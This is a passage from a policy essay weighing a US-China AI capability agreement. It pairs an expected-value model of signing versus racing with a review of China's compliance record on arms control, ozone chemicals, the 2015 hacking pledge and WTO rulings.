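The United States has a different calculation to make, because it has to decide whether to sign before it knows what China will do. Let q be the probability that China cheats. Four outcomes matter:

- C, the value to the United States of mutual restraint
- D, the result if China cheats and the United States catches it in time
- S, the result if China cheats and the United States misses it
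- R, the value of an open race with no agreement

Signing is better than racing if

(1 − q)C + q[pD + (1 − p)S] > R.

The part in square brackets is the average result of being cheated. Suppose that C is 10, D is −2 and S is −20, so that an undetected breach hurts twice as much as mutual restraint helps. At p = 0.8, the bracket is −1.6 − 4 = −5.6. If an open race is worth 0, signing is better when 10 − 15.6q > 0, which requires q to be below 0.64. At p = 0.3, the bracket falls to −14.6 and q must be below 0.41.

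Now suppose that the race itself is dangerous and R is −5. The limits rise to 0.96 and 0.61.

| Highest chance of Chinese cheating at which signing is still better | p = 0.8 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open race worth 0 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Open race worth −5 | 0.96 | 0.61 |

The numbers are only illustrative, and how bad D and S would really be is a question for later. But they show that whether the United States should sign depends on more than whether it trusts China. The United States could think that China would probably cheat and still be better off signing if detection is good. If detection is poor and the race is fairly safe, it should refuse even if it thinks China is more likely than not to comply.

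Whether the deal is worthwhile depends heavily on R. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three ways a race could go wrong for the United States: it could lose, it could provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or the AI itself could win. Someone who takes all three seriously will put R well below zero. Someone who expects America to win safely might put it at 5, which lowers the limits on q to 0.32 and 0.20. If R is higher than C, no promise from China could make the deal worthwhile, which seems close to President Trump's position.

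Lowering R alone counts the danger of racing only when there is no agreement, which makes signing look better than it is. If racing is dangerous, it is also dangerous when it resumes after a breach or when China does it in secret. Reducing D and S by 5 as well gives limits of 0.73 and 0.51, which are still higher than with a safe race, but by much less than when only R is lowered.

The two calculations are connected, because q depends partly on p. In the examples above, a detection rate of 0.3 is below both of China's thresholds, 0.67 and 0.33, so a Chinese government that cared only about the payoff would cheat in either case. That puts q near 1, well over the American limit of 0.41 or 0.61, and the sceptics are right. At a detection rate of 0.8, even the unscrupulous government that Dodge and Hochberg describe would comply, because cheating would have a lower expected payoff.

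Detection can't bring q down to zero, though. Deterrence depends on Beijing's own estimate of p, which may be too low, and a future leader might value the prize more highly. So the size of S matters. Jervis thinks fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else, and that states with a margin for error can wait and see what the other side does. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country could survive a Soviet head start, while supporters thought a head start would almost certainly be catastrophic. The two sides could therefore disagree about the programme even if they agreed about Soviet intentions.

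### What does a record of compliance prove?

Estimating q from how often China has kept its agreements can mislead. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) explains why. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. Many treaties also require little more than governments would have done anyway, so high compliance may reflect undemanding treaties more than reliable governments.

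They compare this to the case of a school board member who wants to know whether rehearsals matter. She counts the concert mistakes made by the orchestra in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and by the orchestra in a district that hasn't. Both make very few, so she decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music.

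Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. As depth increases, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. In their model of two countries with tariffs of 100 percent, the threat of a two-period trade war is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent tariff cut, but even the threat of a permanent trade war can't deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

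Downs and colleagues draw examples from Cold War arms control. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second SALT agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Later treaties made deep cuts, but Downs and colleagues hesitate to count them as proof that deep agreements can work without enforcement, because the Soviet political system was collapsing and Soviet plans would have changed anyway.

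Their best evidence that enforcement matters comes from oil tankers. For more than two decades, governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but ships discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. From 1978 a new convention required tankers to have separate ballast tanks. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo, but compliance became almost perfect. The new rule raised both p and L. An AI agreement might do the same by regulating, where possible, things that inspectors can count, such as chips.

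Downs and colleagues were criticising a more optimistic school, whose leading members included the legal scholars Chayes and Chayes. In *On Compliance* (1993), the two doubt that anyone can measure a country's general level of compliance. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to combine these into one measure. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply, partly because officials follow established rules by habit and partly because treaties reflect the interests of those who negotiate them. They admit that this is an assumption, but say that the opposite view is one too.

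They also argue that many apparent breaches are not deliberate. A treaty's wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the means to keep its promise, or the promised changes may take time. The United States accused the Soviet Union of arms control violations every year, and Chayes and Chayes think all of these accusations were open to dispute except one, about a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States also tested the limits by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during building work, although it had agreed not to hide the silos from Soviet surveillance.

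An AI agreement could easily produce such cases. Negotiators might disagree about whether a cap on training compute covers the work of improving a finished model. A Chinese company might also exceed the cap without Beijing's knowledge, in which case the Chinese government would have failed to enforce the agreement but would not have decided to cheat. An innocent explanation would only partly reassure the United States, however, because a model trained above the cap would be just as powerful whether or not the violation was deliberate.

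Some breaches are plainly deliberate. Japan cheated covertly on the 1922 naval treaty for years before it openly withdrew, and the United States mostly failed to detect the cheating, according to scholarship that Downs and colleagues cite. One Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced, and so was an Italian one. Ambiguous wording can't explain those discrepancies. Domestic politics also kept American officials from responding to some of the violations they did know about.

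Counting the promises China has kept and broken would therefore help little in estimating q under a capability limit. China may have mostly kept promises that required it to give up nothing, where G was small and it had no reason to cheat. Breaking those promises would be a worse sign than breaking more demanding ones, unless China also expected no penalty. The most informative cases are promises that required China to give up something it wanted, in terms clear enough to rule out a misunderstanding.

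## How has China behaved under arms-control agreements?

China has made few arms-control promises that required it to give up something it badly wanted. It belongs to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, has signed a ban on nuclear tests, and has agreed to follow international guidelines on missile exports. But it has never accepted a limit on how many nuclear weapons it can have, the closest parallel to a limit on how powerful its AI can become.

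Most of the accusations against China come from the US government. Each year the State Department has to report to Congress on whether other countries are keeping their agreements. The latest public report appears to be *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), which covers 2024. The department uses the word "violation" only when it has determined that a country broke a binding agreement. If it suspects a breach but is unsure of the facts or the law, it records a "compliance concern". For promises that aren't legally binding, it uses the word "adherence" instead of "compliance".

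In the main public text, the department doesn't find China in violation of any treaty, though it has concerns about biological weapons and nuclear testing. It did find Russia and North Korea in violation of the biological weapons treaty, and Syria in violation of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. It leaves chemical weapons to a separate report and may keep some findings in classified annexes.

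| Commitment | Binding on China? | Outside checks in China | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes, since 1992 | Voluntary, civil reactors only | No entry for China in the 2025 report |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes, since 1997 | Routine inspections | China not among the violators named in 2022; some worry since |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes, since 1984 | None | Compliance concern |
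| Nuclear test ban | Signed in 1996, not in force | Remote sensors only | Accusation of a secret test in 2020 |
| Missile export guidelines | No | None | Chinese firms still sell missile-related goods |

### Nuclear weapons and nuclear exports

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one of its five recognised nuclear-weapon states. It promised not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help countries without them to build their own. The treaty does not cap China's own arsenal, so inspectors have little to check inside the country. China has voluntarily opened its civil reactors to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check for missing nuclear material.

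China's worst conduct on arms control began before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) gives the history. In late 1979 the Chinese government was short of foreign currency, so it told its ministries to start selling surpluses. By 1981 China was exporting nuclear materials without international safeguards. Over the 1980s and 1990s it helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, cooperated with Iran on nuclear technology, and sold missiles to Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Iran. Most of this was dangerous, but China could not break the treaty before joining it.

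China then cut back its nuclear exports sharply. In 1996 it pledged not to assist nuclear facilities outside safeguards, and in 1997 it changed its nuclear export policy. The United States and China had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it operate until the president certified that China's export record was good enough. This gave China a reason to cut back. President Clinton told Congress in January 1998 that China had made substantial progress. The Congressional Research Service doesn't claim that the agreement caused the change, and by then China also needed foreign currency less urgently. Still, this is one of the few cases in which China gave up a trade it had valued, and it did so while the United States was withholding nuclear cooperation that China wanted.

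China's reactor exports to Pakistan remain in dispute. China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, and the group's guidelines rule out building reactors in a country that, like Pakistan, doesn't have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. China has nevertheless agreed to build five reactors at Chashma. The United States accepts only the first two, because China signed those contracts before it joined the group.

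The other dispute is about plutonium. China used to report its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA, but it hasn't done so since 2017, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), an annual estimate by researchers at the Federation of American Scientists. The reports were voluntary, so China broke no treaty by stopping them. But without them, it is harder for outsiders to tell whether the two fast-breeder reactors China is building are civilian, as it insists. By some estimates, the reactors could supply more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, though some experts point out that they would be a very inefficient way to make plutonium for weapons.

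### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons completely and has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chemical plants above certain sizes must declare what they do and accept routine visits. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports that in 2022 the State Department named Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria as having failed to keep the convention, but not China. American diplomats complained at the organisation's meeting in November 2024 about China's interest in toxins and in weapons made from pharmaceutical drugs, though a complaint about research interests is much weaker than a finding that China has a chemical arsenal.

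China's compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is much less clear. The treaty required members to destroy any biological weapons they had or convert them to peaceful use. The U.S. State Department assesses that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, with two production sites, in Beijing and Lingbao. China reportedly made weapons from anthrax, plague, cholera, tularemia, ricin and botulinum toxin.

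China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. If the US State Department's dates for China's old biological weapons programme are right, China broke the convention for several years, but the department doesn't call this a violation. It says only that it doesn't have enough information to determine whether China eliminated the programme. It gives no public evidence for the dates.

Members have also made a political commitment to exchange information about their biological research each year, but only a little over 110 of the 186 sent a report in 2024. China has sent one every year since 1989, but if the Americans are right, it leaves out the most important information. It has never acknowledged having an offensive programme, and it does not report research on marine toxins that the Americans know about.

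The State Department's other concern is work that Chinese military medical institutes did in 2024 on toxins and biotechnology with potential uses in weapons. The convention permits research for protective purposes, such as studying how a toxin kills in order to find an antidote. Whether the work was allowed therefore depends on its purpose, which no inspector has the right to investigate. The department has raised questions about China's compliance in its reports since 1993 and has never resolved them.

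### What the state stopped selling and what firms still sell

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an arrangement among 35 countries to restrict exports of missiles and their parts. It isn't a treaty and has no system for checking whether members comply. China isn't a member but has agreed to follow the regime's guidelines.

The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2026 that, according to official American reports, the Chinese government has ended its direct involvement in spreading nuclear technology and no longer transfers complete missile systems. Companies and individuals in China, however, have continued to sell related goods. In 2018 they supplied controlled missile items to programmes in Iran, North Korea, Syria and Pakistan. In 2022 American officials asked Beijing to investigate a number of cases, but most remained unresolved. In April 2026 the State Department described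 entities in China as Iran's main source for a range of equipment and technology used in its ballistic missiles.

The United States has penalised many of these sellers. It sanctioned three companies in October 2023 and three more in April 2024 for supplying Pakistan's missile programme, and another five in April 2025 for helping to buy propellant ingredients for Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

Lyle Goldstein, a China specialist at Brown University, thinks the sales may well be illegal or lack the government's approval, because Beijing has seemed nervous about such cooperation (Defense Priorities, *China’s missile, nuclear secrets still spreading despite promises of non-proliferation, report says*, 2026). Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, put more of the blame on Beijing. He said in 2017 that China hadn't put enough effort into stopping the sales, and that after 20 years of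 this "it becomes a choice".

Van Diepen's point is strong, because a government with China's powers of surveillance could probably stop more of these sales than it does, especially when the United States has named the companies. The record suggests that Beijing can keep a promise about its own conduct while neglecting to enforce it on businesses. That would matter for AI, because companies train most of China's frontier models. But a handful of large AI companies with huge data centres would be much easier to police than small traders who can close down and reopen under another name.

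### The alleged nuclear test of June 2020

The most serious recent accusation is that China secretly tested a nuclear device. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine of them have not, including China and the United States, which have both signed it. In the meantime, both governments have voluntary moratoria on testing. A global network of sensors already monitors for nuclear explosions, but no country can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty takes effect.

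On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT, and had hidden its explosions because it knew that they broke its commitments. *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (U.S. Delegation to the Conference on Disarmament, 2026) contains the full speech.

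American officials had been more cautious before. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, the State Department said in 2019 that China had probably carried out "multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the previous year, but did not conclude that China had broken the ban. In April 2025, nearly five years after the alleged explosion, the department publicly reported no new problem with China's moratorium, only a continuing concern about secrecy.

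On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, presented seismic evidence for an alleged Chinese nuclear test. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles (720 kilometres) from China's Lop Nur test site, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported that Yeaw said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Six days later he called it a "probable explosion" and said the signal was not typical of mining, according to the Associated Press's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

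Seismologists can often tell an explosion from an earthquake by comparing two kinds of wave. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, which usually produces stronger shear waves. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the signal independently and agreed that its compressional waves were strong. But natural earthquakes can look like this too, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

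Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's monitoring body, was similarly cautious. He said the network had detected two events, 12 seconds apart, but that both were far too small for anyone to determine their cause from this data alone (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more. The coordinates he gave are roughly 60 kilometres apart, though locations for such weak signals are imprecise. Detecting two events also fits slightly less well with Yeaw's account of a single explosion, although the two may be unrelated.

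Small tremors are common in the region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data for a wide area around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June, using past events as templates to find weaker ones. The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June, although analysts have not checked these automatic detections. Twenty of the 30 happened between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, which suggests mining and other industry. The alleged test, at 09:18, falls within those hours, which makes an innocent explanation more plausible but doesn't rule out a test, since a crew might well carry one out during the working day.

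**Could China have muffled it?** A tester can weaken the seismic signal by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. The gas expands into the cavity before it hits the rock, so less of the shock gets into the ground. According to Liang's summary of a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, the greatest reduction on record was a factor of 70, in salt, and the report expected a factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock. China's earlier tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock.

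In September 2026 American officials put the explosion at 10 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). If that is only the apparent yield, the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons, concealed by a cavity in hard rock. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, similarly estimated in February that the yield was perhaps tens of tons without a cavity, and hundreds of tons or even a kiloton with one. Concealing a test in a cavity, known as decoupling, also has practical problems. Kitov estimates that hiding a one-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius, and warns that vaporised rock might leak through cracks to the surface and reveal the test.

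Satellite images are also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the northern test tunnels from March 2020 with others from three days after the alleged test and saw no significant change. But the site is large, and a test elsewhere on it or deep inside a tunnel might not be visible to a satellite.

China had reasons to test. It carried out only 45 tests before stopping in 1996, while the United States carried out more than a thousand, so Chinese designers have less data. The National Academies thought explosions under 100 tons could help with safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, and larger ones, up to a kiloton, could help a country improve its designs. Tong Zhao, an expert on Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes the accusation seriously because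 it fits years of visible activity at Lop Nur, including at least one new tunnel. Rodgers and Bermudez add that a safety experiment might have produced a nuclear explosion by accident, as some American ones did in the 1950s. An accident is hard to reconcile with DiNanno's claim that China took elaborate steps to hide the blast.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. The second claim has some basis, since President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno mentioned this just before accusing China. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) reports that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation as of 17 February. Yeaw declined to say whether the United States had any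 intelligence beyond the seismic readings.

A seismic event near Lop Nur may have been an explosion, but the public data can't show that it was a nuclear one.

Even a proven Chinese test would be hard to classify legally. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, so China would not have violated it in the ordinary sense. But China has signed it, and international law expects a country that is still deciding whether to ratify a treaty it has signed to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose. A secret test could well do that. It would also break China's voluntary moratorium, which the State Department would treat as a failure of adherence. The treaty doesn't define a nuclear explosion, as Rodgers and Bermudez note, but Yeaw has acknowledged that all five recognised nuclear powers agreed during the negotiations to ban any test that sets off a self-sustaining chain reaction. China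 would also have had less reason to hide a test in a muffling chamber if it had thought the test was permitted.

Inspectors might be able to find out what happened, but neither country has made that possible. According to Yeaw, China refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows them to its own site in Nevada. The United States has not ratified the treaty that would allow inspections, and in October 2026 its mission to the United Nations dismissed the treaty as unverifiable. CNN reported the same month that the two governments had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, and that China had proposed exchanging visits to weapons laboratories. Senior Chinese officials denied proposing any visits.

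### How much of the record comes from Washington?

Almost every accusation here starts with the United States, which is China's rival and often keeps its evidence secret. Its estimates of China's arsenal have sometimes been badly wrong. In 1984 the Pentagon's intelligence agency projected that China could have more than 800 nuclear warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's estimate in 2020 was in the low 200s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised the 2020 report for accusing other countries while "offering little evidence".

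This is a reason to discount the accusations, but not to dismiss them. The State Department has usually chosen to write "concern" where it could have written "violation", which a government interested only in propaganda would be unlikely to do. There is also reason to doubt China's denials. Its government has barely acknowledged the three large fields of missile silos it has built in recent years, although anyone can see them in commercial satellite pictures.

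China's record looks best where outsiders can check it. The State Department's public report contains no complaint about the safeguards on China's civil reactors. Inspectors also have access to China's chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Washington did not accuse China of violating in 2022. Neither case is a demanding test of compliance, because China chose to open its reactors and there is no sign that it badly wanted chemical weapons.

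The halt to nuclear testing is more informative. China carried out its last acknowledged test in 1996. Stopping was a bigger sacrifice for China than for the United States, because China had done so few tests. Sensors around the world would have picked up any later test of normal size. If DiNanno is right, China kept the part of its commitment that others could monitor and cheated on the part they couldn't. If he is wrong, it has kept the whole commitment for 30 years, despite the sacrifice and without being legally bound to.

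### Refusing to negotiate

China has openly refused to limit its nuclear arsenal. In his first term, President Trump tried and failed to bring China into a three-way agreement with the United States and Russia. Chinese and American officials met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in July 2024, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

China usually explains its refusal to join three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia by saying that its arsenal is much smaller. In February 2026 Ambassador Shen Jian called it "unfair, unreasonable and unfeasible" to expect China to join. China has traditionally said that the other two countries must make deep cuts first.

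China's nuclear arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, but the gap is shrinking. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China had about 620 warheads in 2026, roughly three times the Pentagon's figure for 2020. The Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. The Pentagon also reported that China had loaded missiles into about 100 of its new silos, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*. In a white paper, China nevertheless maintained that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race."

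These figures are uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues' estimate of 620 warheads depends on the assumption that China has already made up to 160 for its new silos. They see no evidence that China will catch up with the United States, although Yeaw has said it may do so within four or five years. The Pentagon once projected that China would have 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile, but it no longer repeats that figure.

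Refusing a limit is not cheating, but the non-proliferation treaty obliges its members to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. China walked out of talks while tripling its arsenal, which does little to honour that obligation. China could reply that the United States and Russia, which have by far the most warheads, have the same duty, and that New START, the last treaty limiting their arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

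In Senate testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, DiNanno (2026) argued that China used New START's legal limits on American and Russian forces to begin its own expansion. China did build up while the treaty was in force, but the treaty left the United States and Russia with far more warheads than China, and American intelligence agencies give other reasons for the build-up. According to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, the agencies report that Beijing considers nuclear modernisation critical to its competition with the United States, and probably fears that Trump's planned missile defences would make Washington more willing to attack China in a crisis. New START did not cover China, so DiNanno's argument supports including China in an agreement more than it supports refusing to sign one with it.

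The nuclear talks give two reasons to expect trouble with an AI agreement. China resisted nuclear limits while it was behind, and it is behind in AI too. It also broke off the talks because of an unrelated dispute over Taiwan. An AI agreement that depended on regular meetings or inspections could stall in the same way, even if neither side had cheated.

China may have slightly softened its demand that the United States and Russia make deep nuclear cuts before it will negotiate. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but agreed on no limits. A similar dialogue among the five recognised nuclear powers has run since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). But the Association's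 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi did not repeat the demand for deep cuts. That morning Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, it offers to do so if the United States gives up 2,000 warheads. If that is accurate, China has at least stated a specific condition, though Trump called it "a hard thing to do".

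## Has China kept other international promises?

Outside arms control, China has made promises that would cost its companies money or restrict its spying. These are a better test of whether China keeps its word than a ban on weapons it may not have wanted. Four of them concern a banned gas, commercial hacking, trade rules and purchases of American goods, and China's record on them is uneven.

### The gas that came back

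The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that destroy it. One of these is CFC-11, which manufacturers used to puff up insulating foam. Developing countries had to stop making CFC-11 by 2010. China joined in 1991 and officially met the deadline, with help from a fund that rich countries pay into. China has received the largest share of that money (Yang, 2024, *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

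The treaty relied mainly on each country's own reports. Scientists who measure the air at remote sites found the first sign that somebody was still making CFC-11. Once production stops, the gas can come only from old foam and equipment, so the amount in the atmosphere should fall steadily. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that after 2012 the amount was falling only about half as fast as before.

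Two measurements suggested where the emissions were coming from. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 percent, which pointed to new emissions in the north. And at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was high in CFC-11 had begun to contain high levels of other industrial gases too, including some that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. Based on a simple model, emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, though changes in the movement of air might account for as much as half of that.

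Montzka and colleagues also thought it improbable that the gas was leaking from demolished buildings, which left new, unreported production as the explanation. For demolition to be the source, old foam would have had to release its gas twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling.

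In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, used stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern mainland China. Most of that share came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to NOAA (2021), the US agency that runs one of the two global monitoring networks. Nobody has located the source of the remainder, because few stations cover Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

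*Blowing It* (2018), a report by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, presented evidence from 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces and called the use of CFC-11 in foam insulation "widespread and pervasive". The group thought small foam makers had secretly gone back to the banned gas to save money, because a legal substitute became more expensive after China tightened its building standards in 2012 and began phasing out the substitute in 2013.

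China at first denounced the campaigners' report, calling it "baseless accusations" at a treaty meeting in July 2018. But China later said that its officials had demolished two hidden CFC-11 factories that same month, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop. By November, China was telling the other treaty members that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

According to that account, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), inspectors then visited 1,172 companies in late 2018 and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, or roughly $200,000. They found a third illegal factory in May 2019. From that June, the environment ministry also stationed officials at all 16 plants that produce carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11, as a by-product.

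Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that they fell 26 percent in a single year, back to about the level of 2008 to 2012. Eastern China accounted for around 60 percent of the decline since the peak years, though with a wide margin of error. The fall was complete before the end of 2019, so the pandemic can't explain it. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, called the episode the first known substantive violation of the treaty, and quoted Montzka as saying the treaty appeared to have passed a major test.

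It is unclear how much exposure contributed to the decline. The inspectors found only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11 at the three factories, while extra emissions from eastern China had been several thousand tonnes a year. They may have missed most of the producers, or many producers may have shut down before the inspectors arrived. Emissions of related chemicals suggest that Chinese production was already falling in 2017 and 2018, so part of the decline may have begun before the scientists published in May 2018. Even so, Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement in China and elsewhere probably caused the decline.

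The central government doesn't seem to have organised the cheating. Yang attributes it to small, hidden firms and to regulators who didn't expect anyone to use CFC-11 again. But Beijing knew that some firms were breaking the rule, though perhaps not how many. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported that the authorities had handled 14 cases involving CFC-11 and destroyed 84 tonnes of it between 2010 and mid-2018.

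Since then, the evidence on other gases has been mixed. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that China phased out a related gas. The evidence on HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that chemical plants produce as a by-product, is more worrying. Environmental Health News' *China's chemical plants release dangerous greenhouse gas far above reported levels* reports that global emissions in 2023 were five times what countries had reported, with 40 percent traced to eastern China. A breach would be harder to prove this time, because the treaty requires plants to destroy the gas only "to the extent practicable".

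### The pledge against commercial hacking

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The pledge wasn't legally binding and had no inspectors. It also didn't cover ordinary espionage, so a Chinese agency could still steal the design of a fighter jet for the air force, but not the design of an airliner for a Chinese manufacturer. Someone who detects files leaving a company's network can't always tell which kind of theft it is.

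China made the promise under pressure. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and in August 2015 newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate shortly before his own visit.

FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients, published the best-known measurement of what followed. In June 2016 it reported that the number of intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But in October 2015 another security company, CrowdStrike, had reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the pledge, starting the next day.

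FireEye's figures also show that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the promise can't have caused all of it. The indictments, the threat of sanctions and Xi's effort to tighten control of the armed forces fit the timing better. Xi's effort may have stopped military hackers from stealing for private clients on the side.

China's hackers may also have become harder to catch, which would be the least reassuring explanation. Commercial hacking appears to have shifted from the military to the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence service with more careful methods. FireEye could count only detected intrusions, and it described the remaining activity as more focused and still successful. These explanations could all be true, and public evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

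American officials later concluded that China was breaking the pledge. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative found that Chinese hacking for commercial gain had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement, though he also said attacks had dropped dramatically after it. In December the Justice Department charged two men with a long hacking campaign against companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security.

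China denied the charges. As with the arms-control accusations, the evidence came largely from the United States, and security companies profit from public fear of hackers. But Britain, Australia and other allies publicly supported the December accusation. Most likely, hacking did fall for a time, and Beijing accepted this mainly to avoid sanctions. When American officials accused China again in 2018, the two countries were already in a trade war, so the threat of further economic penalties probably deterred it less.

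### The World Trade Organization

China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after 15 years of negotiations. It cut its average tariff from about 15 percent to under 10 percent and revised thousands of laws. Unlike the hacking pledge, WTO membership lets a country challenge another member's policy before a panel. If the challenge succeeds, the other member must change the policy or face retaliation.

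China has a fairly good record of obeying these rulings. In 2018 James Bacchus, a former WTO judge, and two colleagues at the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reviewed the 22 completed disputes against China. They found that China had taken some step towards opening its market in all but one. For example, the United States, the European Union and Japan won a case in 2014 against China's quotas and duties on exports of rare earths, metals that electronics manufacturers need. China abolished the quotas and duties the following year. That was a sacrifice, because China dominated the world's supply and the restrictions gave its own manufacturers cheaper materials.

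But China is often slow, and it sometimes changes a rule without giving foreign companies what they expected. In 2012 a panel ruled for the United States in a case about China's restrictions on foreign companies that process card payments. China announced that it would open the market, but it didn't license an American card network until 2020, when it approved a joint venture by American Express.

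The US Trade Representative's main complaint is that China gives heavy subsidies, favours state-owned companies, and presses foreign firms to hand over technology in return for access to its market. World Trade Organization (WTO) rulings seldom address this conduct. In January 2018, in its required annual report to Congress on China's compliance, the Trade Representative wrote that the United States had "erred" in supporting China's entry to the WTO on terms that failed to make China a market economy.

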